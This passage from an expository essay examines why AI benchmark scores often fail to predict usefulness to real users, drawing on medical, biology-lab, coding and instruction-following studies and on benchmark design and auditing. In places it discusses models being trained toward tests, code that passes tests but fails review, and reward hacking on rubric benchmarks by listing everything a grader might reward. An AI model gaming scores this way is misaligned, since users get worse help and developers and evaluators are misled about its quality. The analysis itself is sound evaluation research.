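where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5 points in every case.

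| Models compared | Standard deviation of usefulness | Correlation with score | Chance that the higher scorer of two is more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large, old and new | 20 points | 0.97 | 92% |
| Close rivals | 2 points | 0.37 | 62% |

The test is equally accurate in both rows, but the differences it has to detect are smaller in the second. Most buyers face the situation in the second row, since few are choosing between a leading model and one from three years ago.

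A strong correlation between scores and usefulness across many models can't show whether raising one model's score helps its users, because tuning can raise the score while making the model less useful. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a benchmark, and their usefulness is 35, 55 and 75. Each developer then trains towards the test, which raises the score by 5 points and lowers usefulness by 3. Across all six versions, the correlation is still 0.97. A researcher who saw only that figure would call the benchmark an excellent predictor, even though every developer who trained towards it made their model worse.

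The tests that companies now advertise most are also different from the ones that Schaeffer and colleagues validated. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, appearing in 46.8% of them. They classify ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part, and only IFEval as testing instruction following. No benchmark in the data covered bias, harm or safety, areas where the Llama 2 ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

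Baack and colleagues didn't measure outcomes for users, so we can't tell from their data whether AIME scores predict anything a customer would notice. The data do suggest that doubts about a test have little effect on its use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the test's appearances in announcements came after that report.

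### Patients and chatbots

People can also prefer an answer without getting a good result from it. The best-known study of this difference is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, later published in Nature Medicine. It tested models on medical tasks, first alone and then with ordinary people using them. The models did well alone, but people randomly assigned to use them did no better than people without them.

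*Почему ИИ не подскажет вам правильный диагноз, хотя знает больше врачей* (2026), from the Russian science site Hi-News.ru, attributes the breakdown to how people talked with the chatbots, not to any lack of medical knowledge in the models. An exam question gives the relevant facts in one paragraph, but a person with a headache doesn't know which facts are relevant and then has to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe.

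The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 90% of the time, and the user picks it out from the other suggestions 60% of the time. The user gets the right answer in 38% of cases (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6). A perfect model would raise that to only 42%, while users who always mentioned the symptom would raise it to 54%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a developer could improve a medical exam score for years with little effect on patients.

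Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues that the public needs to learn how to use commercial AI tools. But patients don't have to take a course before they see a doctor, because it is the doctor's job to ask the right questions. A model could also ask more of these questions.

*MentalHospital* (2026) suggests that current models are weaker at asking questions than at answering them. It tested 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations, with no real patients. The trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 points on five objective measures. Experts were rated 4.25 for interviewing and the best models 3.72, but the best models were rated higher than the experts for the rigour of their diagnoses (3.14 against 2.54) and the suitability of their treatments (3.48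 against 2.96).

*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which doctors watched all of the chatbot's conversations with patients. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The result suggests that a model that leads the conversation can work in a clinic. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that patients were better off. It also took place at a single hospital, and Google's parent company paid for it.

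### Novices in a laboratory

Biology shows a similar contrast between test scores and human performance. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do the physical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. They also had the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

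| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, shown in the first row. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

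People with access to the models did better on other measures. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated success rate was about 1.4 times that of people without the models, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The results are best read as showing a modest benefit of uncertain size, well below what someone might expect from a tool that outscores experts on tests.

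Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, and their records give a little support to each. First, experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a more precise question, but a beginner may not. For one task, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants who used models requested the right materials no more often than those who did not. Second, written tests do not measure manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

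The second explanation is that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. Despite four hours of training beforehand, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more confident that they would have helped.

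### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Coding allows a cleaner comparison because the same work can have both a benchmark score and a judgement from the people it is for. The testing organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

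Maintainers sometimes disagree about whether work is good, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted counts as 50%. This assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good work from models about as often as good work from people. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 points below the benchmark score before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

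The maintainers rejected some changes for ignoring the project's standards or being badly written, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the bug. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the benchmark score rose while the share of acceptable changes barely changed. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now passed them but fell short on quality. A maintainer might find these easier to repair than attempts that fail the tests, but the benchmark counts them as finished.

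The tests in SWE-bench Verified therefore reject some correct solutions and pass some changes that should fail. OpenAI's audit found the first fault. METR found it in one of the 27 tasks it checked, while the second fault was common.

Each model in METR's study had one attempt, while a human developer would revise the work after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR therefore does not conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient. The result is evidence against assuming that a model with a score of 60% can finish 60% of a project's open issues unaided.

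### Do developers work faster?

A developer who can revise a model's work may benefit from it even when a maintainer would reject the first draft. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

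In the METR study, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken about 80. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the result is plausible for that period, and is now less sure of their own sense of working faster with AI.

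According to METR, the best models of the time could solve about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Such a model can still slow people down. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Trying the model first takes 40 minutes, including writing the instructions and checking the result, and works half the time. When it fails, the developer starts again by hand. The average is then 40 + 0.5 × 60, or 70 minutes, which is 17% longer than working without the model. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the average drops to 52 minutes. In this example, the break-even point is a success rate of two-thirds. A benchmark score can therefore rise a long way before users save any time, after which each further increase saves them more.

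The break-even point depends on the developer and the task. Someone who has known a project for years needs less help with it and works quickly without AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) assigned 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI features made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues say that their own result does not mean AI is useless elsewhere, and that later models might speed up the same developers.

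Later models probably did speed developers up. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, but the estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided any issue that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. In a progress report, METR (2026) wrote that recent models bring "material acceleration".

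### Is the distance growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they object that most tests of that possibility use tasks with a clear right answer. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation.

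Rejected papers are evidence of a gap, but only repeated measurements can show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. METR's review of code found a rough trend, with adjusted acceptance rates rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap appeared to shrink.

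Averages can also hide failures that matter in open-ended work. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 separate programs for the same analysis. Three did not run. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, so a user who asked once would have had a 40% chance of getting a program that good. None matched the best human entries. Two made errors more than 100 billion times the natural spread of the data, because of subtle mistakes such as weighting the data wrongly. Those errors would be obvious to anyone who checked the output, but another faulty program was wrong by only about three times the natural spread, which a beginner could miss. The study tested only one task and one model, which newer models have since replaced.

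METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed at work. The median reported gains in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times across three questions. Value and speed can differ because AI makes it quick to build things that weren't worth building, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. On one of the three questions, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026.

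The developers who were slower in 2025 also thought they were faster, so these figures are probably much too high. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains. METR could examine published work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and it concluded that both were exaggerating. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. But the survey and the second experiment both suggest that newer models, which have higher scores, help developers more, even if the gains are much smaller than the scores or the users' estimates imply.

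### Four reasons for the gap

When a high-scoring model fails to help people, the cause may be the test, the interface, the users' behaviour, or the developer's efforts to raise the score, and Goodhart's law describes only the last of these.

| Finding | Most likely causes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks did not predict ratings for language help | Test | Most of the 160 benchmarks measured something else |
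| Patients with chatbots did no better than those without | Interface and users' behaviour | The models did well on their own |
| Novices with models seldom finished the laboratory work | Test and interface, perhaps users' behaviour | Written questions leave out manual skill, and people learned more from videos |
| Maintainers rejected code that had passed | Test, perhaps optimisation | Automatic checks ignore quality and some side effects |
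| Developers were slower with AI in 2025 | Test and users' behaviour | A benchmark does not count the time spent on checking, and developers misjudged when AI would help |

The result in the last row partly reflects how the developers used the AI, since they were free to ignore it. Being allowed to use it slowed them down, so they must sometimes have used it where it didn't save time.

The effects of a poor interface are hard to separate from users' mistakes. If people leave out a symptom, the fault could be theirs for not mentioning it or the chatbot's for not asking. Researchers could compare two interfaces using the same model and similar users, or give half the users more training. Hong and colleagues trained everyone before dividing them into groups, so their trial can't show how much the training helped.

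Developers reward models for passing tests, which could favour code that passes but is otherwise poor. This may partly explain why maintainers rejected the code. Leaked answers are a less likely cause of the gap between test scores and acceptance rates. A model that had memorised the original fix would reproduce a change the maintainers had already accepted, so both its score and its acceptance rate would rise. If training on tests were to blame, the gap should widen as developers do more of it, but METR's figures are too uncertain to show whether it has.

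The clearest evidence of Goodhart's law in language models still comes from controlled training experiments, such as Yoon and colleagues' work on constraint rewards, in which AI judges rated the answers. None of the user studies described here had people use the same model before and after its developer trained it towards a benchmark, which would be needed to show the same harm to users.

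## Building tests that stand closer to what users need

Developers cannot run a trial with patients or programmers for every checkpoint, so test makers have tried to bring benchmarks closer to real use. They have changed where the requests come from, what the score covers and who can see the questions. Each change fixes a known flaw but still leaves some way for a model to score well without being useful.

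### Requests from real conversations

The obvious way to make tests match users' requests is to collect real ones. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free public website and recorded what consenting users typed. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered more than a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Real requests are messier than test items. For example, one user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without saying what they wanted to know.

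*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns part of this collection into a test. The team removed very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic content and everything not in English. They then dropped requests that three models all rated easy. People reviewed a random sample of the rest and kept 1,024 tasks. The WildChat team held back almost 15,000 conversations from its public release for this purpose, so that training on WildChat would not expose models to the test.

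Two models wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people checked the checklists. One user asked for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with factual data and some ancient Indian history. The checklist for this task covers each of these conditions and includes a question about whether the essay has a clear structure, which the user never mentioned. Unlike an IFBench score, an evaluation based on the checklist therefore reflects the whole request and some unstated expectations.

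An AI judge uses the checklist to mark each answer from 1 to 10, or to compare it with answers from three other models. In a comparison, a clear win adds 1 point, a narrow win adds 0.5 and a tie adds nothing. Losses subtract the same amounts. A narrow win counts as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters. The team recommends setting this limit at 500 characters.

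For six leading models, the comparison score had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena ratings on hard English prompts. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.86 to nearly 1, and ArenaHard's 0.91 falls within that range. Across 14 models, the comparison score still had the highest correlation, at about 0.97. But AlpacaEval, a test that a model can win by giving the same meaningless answer to every prompt, had a slightly higher correlation than the 1-to-10 score, which reached 0.94.

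These correlations compare rankings of models, so they do not show whether the judge and a person would agree about a particular answer. Arena's votes are also the standard for these correlations, and Lin and colleagues chose the 500-character limit because its results best matched those votes. Any taste that voters and AI judges share will raise the correlation without making the test a better guide to usefulness. The length rule is also incomplete, because a long answer that the judge calls "much better" keeps its full point.

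WildChat also leaves out most of the public. The site was on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and links on Reddit brought in more visitors. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free access without an account may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted forbidden content. People with paid or company accounts had little reason to use it. The paper also notes that heavy users dominate. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 61.9% were requests for help with writing and 6.3% for factual information, whereas OpenAI put each at 24% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, although the categories and dates differ.

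A bigger collection is not necessarily more representative. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later WildChat release, had to remove 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. It also left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of the traffic that was not really conversation.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks one at a time. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "keep the persona of a tour guide". A program cannot reliably check whether an answer does this, but a judge deciding only this question has less room for personal taste than one choosing the better of two answers.

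OpenAI's HealthBench applies rubrics to health advice. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Each criterion has a point value, and some values are negative to penalize harmful content. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

In an invented rubric for answering a message about chest pain, an answer gets 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for using plain language, and loses 8 for calling the pain harmless. A plainly written answer that recommends an ambulance but adds that the pain is probably harmless scores (10 + 5 − 8)/20, or 35%.

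*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored the same benchmark by a different rule, which gives points for avoiding a penalty. In the chest-pain example, an empty answer would score 8/28, or 29%, instead of zero. So two HealthBench scores are comparable only if the testers added up the points the same way. The same paper found that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria ask for something to be present in the answer. A model can probably raise its score by mentioning everything a doctor might have listed, but that is not what a frightened person needs to read.

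GPT-4.1 grades the answers in HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its grades matched those of doctors about as often as doctors matched one another. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, were scoring higher than doctors' own answers, but GPT-4.1 was grading its own work. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that the conversations are also simulated, and came from language models and from people trying to expose weaknesses. Because the patient's words are written in advance, the test cannot reproduce the problem in the Oxford study, where communication between people and chatbots broke down.

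*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests instruction following with 1,645 prompts written by hired experts. Each prompt's writer also wrote its rubric, so the criteria should reflect what that person wanted. Some prompts contain six or more instructions at once, some depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and some come with a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. An answer passes only if an AI judge finds that it meets every criterion. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.9%.

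Under this all-or-nothing rule, a model that meets each criterion 96% of the time would pass only 75% of tasks with seven criteria, if its failures were independent. Whether the rule suits users depends on the request, since a missed condition can ruin a legal notice but hardly matters in a holiday plan.

He and colleagues also avoided prompts with unclear intentions and prompts that test factual knowledge, to keep the focus on following instructions. An answer can therefore pass even if its facts are wrong. The experts kept only prompts on which a particular model had failed, so the mix of tasks reflects that model's weaknesses more than what users usually ask for.

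Longer pieces of work are harder to break into criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead had professionals compare finished work. The OpenAI team collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and can involve spreadsheets, slides or design files. Other experts in the same occupation ranked the models' work against a human professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that first round, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

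This comes closer to a customer's judgement than most tests do, but it is very expensive. Each model produced three answers to each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons at over an hour each, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts. That is close enough that developers may be tempted to use the grader as a cheaper substitute for experts, and they could then train a model to score well on it.

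Presentation affects the scores here too. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to inspect its layouts, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. Customers would welcome that improvement, but it is little evidence that the analysis is sound. The blinding was also imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

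GDPval's tasks also come with all the necessary context and allow only one attempt. At work, finding out what a manager wants can be a large part of the job. Models did worse when the team gave them less context.

### Several turns and mixed requirements

Users often add conditions as a conversation goes on and expect the model to keep following the earlier ones. ComplexIF, from November 2026, tests this by spreading requirements over as many as ten user turns and scoring only the final answer. In one part of the test, a program checks one to three of IFBench's constraints per task. In the other, each task has a rubric averaging about seven items, and an AI judge marks most of them. Xu, Chen and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts, which removes impossible combinations.

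Of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the program-checked tasks, with 48.4% against an average of 25.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the rubric tasks, where scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Models did worse as the number of constraints rose, passing on average 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Conversation length had no visible effect between four and ten turns, and models met old constraints as often as recent ones. This suggests that a user's request is more likely to fail if it has several awkward conditions than if it has few but comes in a long conversation.

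The program-checked part still scores only the constraints, so it has the same main fault as IFBench. The rubric part's weakness is its reliance on Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first. Claude wrote the user turns and rubric items and was one of the three judges, and tasks counted as solvable based on whether Claude could solve them. Bias in the judging cannot explain much of its lead, because all three judges ranked the models almost identically, but selecting tasks that Claude could solve may have helped it.

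The models' rankings are more dependable than their scores. The choice of judge moved a model's rubric score by 7.1 points on average, so a company that wants a model to pass 75% of such tasks could accept or reject the same model depending on the judge.

LIFT-Bench, from October 2026, includes the main task in its score. Each of its 784 items asks for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and sets requirements for particular sections. For example, an article on the ice hockey world championships must include a section in German on their origins. Programs check conditions such as language and word counts, while an AI judge checks the required content. Following the outline counts for only 10% of the score, so a model cannot score well by formatting an empty document correctly.

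With an outline, the strongest models scored close to the maximum of 1, and GPT-5.5 came first with an average of 0.96. Without one, tasks had far fewer requirements, but each applied to the whole document. No model scored above 0.85 on these tasks, and GPT-5.5 fell to fifth. Kimi K3, an open model from China, had the highest overall average, at 0.90. Someone who wants a model to fill in detailed templates might therefore choose a different one from someone who gives a few general rules.

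Generating LIFT-Bench's tasks by program from Wikipedia topics allows more control over them but makes them less realistic. For example, the hockey history section that must be in German must also contain the English word "tournament" at least three times. *LIFT* acknowledges that nothing checks whether a task's constraints conflict. The AI judge also makes mistakes. Its F1 score against human verdicts was 0.73, where 1 would mean that it passed every correct item and no wrong ones.

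### Fresh and private questions

Better questions still leak into training data once they are public, so some test makers keep replacing them. LiveBench adds questions based on recent material and scores them against stored answers. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem was published, so a tester can use only problems published after a model's training ended, which the model cannot have memorised.

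A model tested on new questions can still have practised the format, like the models that did well on MMLU-style questions. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new model gets 60% on this month's questions and an old one got 65% on last year's, the new questions may simply be harder. The tester has to run both models on the same set to find out.

Test makers can keep their questions secret, but only partly, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. *LeakScale* (2026) recommends that test makers keep private variants of their questions and use them to measure how much exposure to the questions raises scores. In its experiments, the effect of exposure extended beyond the exact wording and varied between set-ups, so deleting exact copies from the training data would not remove all of it.

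Outsiders also can't look for mistakes in a private test. METR had the tasks and tests from SWE-bench Verified, so it could show that maintainers rejected code that had passed. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement what this test contains or how the company checked it. GDPval is a compromise, with 220 public tasks and 1,100 private ones. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks for faults, and a model that does much better on those than on the private ones has probably seen the public tasks or similar ones.

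### Checking the tests themselves

Any of these designs can fail through carelessness, which is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether each benchmark measures what it claims to measure.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
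| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Used exact matching for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Used human ratings for at least some of the scoring | 13.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who checked the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies released without a conference paper, including some that appear most often in product announcements.

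Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. Test makers should define the skill, measure only that skill, choose representative items, state the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. For example, students take the AIME mathematics competition without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

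The checklist is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that benchmarks that follow it are better at predicting users' results. A benchmark could satisfy every item and still test a skill that a particular user doesn't need, such as poetry metre for an accountant.

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for benchmarks already in use, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a second score for that part. The same rules would apply to companies' internal tests. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI has withdrawn support for two coding benchmarks without publishing its verdicts on individual tasks, so others cannot recalculate the old scores.

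A second score that leaves out faulty tasks can change which model looks better. In an invented test of 500 tasks, reviewers find 80 to be faulty. Model A passes 60 of the faulty tasks and 320 of the others, while model B passes 20 and 350. Model A leads by 76% to 74% on the full test, but model B leads by 83% to 76% on the sound tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed flawed tasks from five real benchmarks and found that scores changed enough to affect ranking decisions, even when it removed only the tasks with major faults.

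Audits are rarely conclusive, however. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) looked for signs that models did better on a benchmark than on comparable public tasks. Every estimate suggested they did, but none of the main estimates for the top three systems was clearly different from zero. The paper's scoring method also failed its validation, which left two of the three hypotheses unresolved. The paper recommends reporting how strong each piece of evidence is instead of labelling a benchmark "clean" or "contaminated". A company could still exploit an audit trail by choosing the "cleaner" subset after seeing which one favours its model, so the reviewers should choose the subset before they see the scores.

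### Estimating the gap in one model

None of these tests measures whether a particular round of fine-tuning helped a developer's own users. The developer can get a rough answer by taking three measurements of the model before and after tuning.

1. Measure the change on the benchmark that guided the tuning.
2. Measure the change on a fresh test of the same skill. Write new items, and vary the format, so that practice with the old format does not help.
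3. Draw a random sample of recent user prompts. Have raters who do not know which version wrote which answer decide whether each answer serves the whole request, including its conditions and the main task. The change in the share of successful answers is the third measurement.

The prompts should include easy and vague ones, because users send those too. Ideally the raters are the people who wrote the prompts. With invented results, the calculation might look like this:

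| Measurement | Change after tuning |
|---|---|
| Benchmark that guided the tuning | +12 points |
| Fresh test of the same skill | +5 points |
| Users' prompts | −1 point |

The benchmark and user results differ by 13 points. Of these, 7 (12 − 5) are overfitting in a broad sense, meaning gains that depended on the benchmark's own items or format. The other 6 (5 − (−1)) are mismatch, meaning a real gain in the skill that did not improve answers for users overall.

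A model's test score can rise more than its score on users' prompts even if the model hasn't become worse at anything. If only 20% of users' prompts call for the tested skill, a 5-point gain on those prompts adds 1 point overall. For the overall change to be −1, the model must have become 2.5 points worse on the other 80% (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2.5 = −1). So of the 6-point gap between +5 and −1, 4 points come from the skill's limited relevance and 2 from damage elsewhere. A developer can separate the two by labelling the prompts that need the skill, and only the damage needs fixing.

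Such small changes are hard to measure. If raters also choose the better answer for each of 500 prompts and the tuned version wins half the time, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

The margin of error for the change in successful answers depends on how often the two versions get different verdicts. If their verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts, the margin is also about 4.4 points. The true effect on users could then be anywhere from −5.4 to +3.4 points, so the developer cannot say that tuning made the model worse. If the fresh test has a margin of 3 points, the estimated mismatch is 6 plus or minus 5.3 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

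Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 9,600. Five hundred prompts are enough to catch a serious decline, such as 10 points, or to show that users saw less than the full benefit of a 12-point gain on the benchmark. Raters' mistakes and a poor choice of prompts add errors that this formula does not account for.

### When the new test becomes the target

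A developer can optimise for any of these tests, including the better ones. In *LIFT*, for example, the program that generated LIFT-Bench also generated a set of training tasks, with the benchmark's scoring rule as the reward. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these tasks and tested it on several benchmarks (scores out of 100).

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 82.2 |
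| IFEval | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (another rubric test) | 32.4 | 32.7 |

The model gained 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and about 1 point or less on everything else. When the team trained the same model on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints, its answers became very short. That did not happen here, so including the content in the reward seems to have helped. The training may also have made the model much more useful to people who draft documents from detailed outlines. But a buyer who saw only the LIFT-Bench score would think the model had become almost twice as good at following instructions.

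Reusing the sample of user prompts can make it less reliable in the same way. A team that uses the same 500 prompts to choose among many candidate models needs new prompts, and preferably new raters, to find out how good the chosen model is.

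## Training on user feedback and combined rewards

A developer who finds that tuning has made a model less useful can change the training. The options include adding an objective that protects neglected skills, taking rewards from real users, scoring answers against a list of criteria, and optimising less. Each option requires more computing or labelling, or makes the answers worse in some other way.

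### The alignment tax

Training a language model on users' preferences can lower its test scores. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on human preferences in 2022, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public datasets. These included HellaSwag, the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, and a test of French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax".

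The loss on SQuAD would have affected few of OpenAI's customers, since questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of their prompts. But a company that used GPT-3 to answer questions about its own documents might have had good reason to keep the older model. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid such losses because they encourage people to choose models that are more capable at these tasks but less aligned with what users want.

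Their solution was to train on a combined objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for answer y to a customer's prompt x.

The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the answer's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the SFT model that training started from. If an answer with a reward of 2 has become ten times as probable, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces the reward to 1.77.

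In the third term, z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. The term is higher when the model still predicts that text well, and γ sets the term's weight.

Adding the third term reduced the losses on every dataset and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, while labellers liked the answers about as much as before. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. In a separate test of different values for γ, one value reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP while lowering the reward only slightly. Increasing β, which strengthens the KL penalty, sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the two scores.

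A plausible reason is that the KL penalty applies to answers to customers' prompts, where labellers wanted the model to change, while the pretraining term applies to other text. Training the largest InstructGPT this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had needed.

The alignment tax is not inevitable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported severe losses in Anthropic's smaller models but gains in its larger ones, without mixing in pretraining data. The larger models improved on HellaSwag, for example, where InstructGPT had got worse. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, data and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

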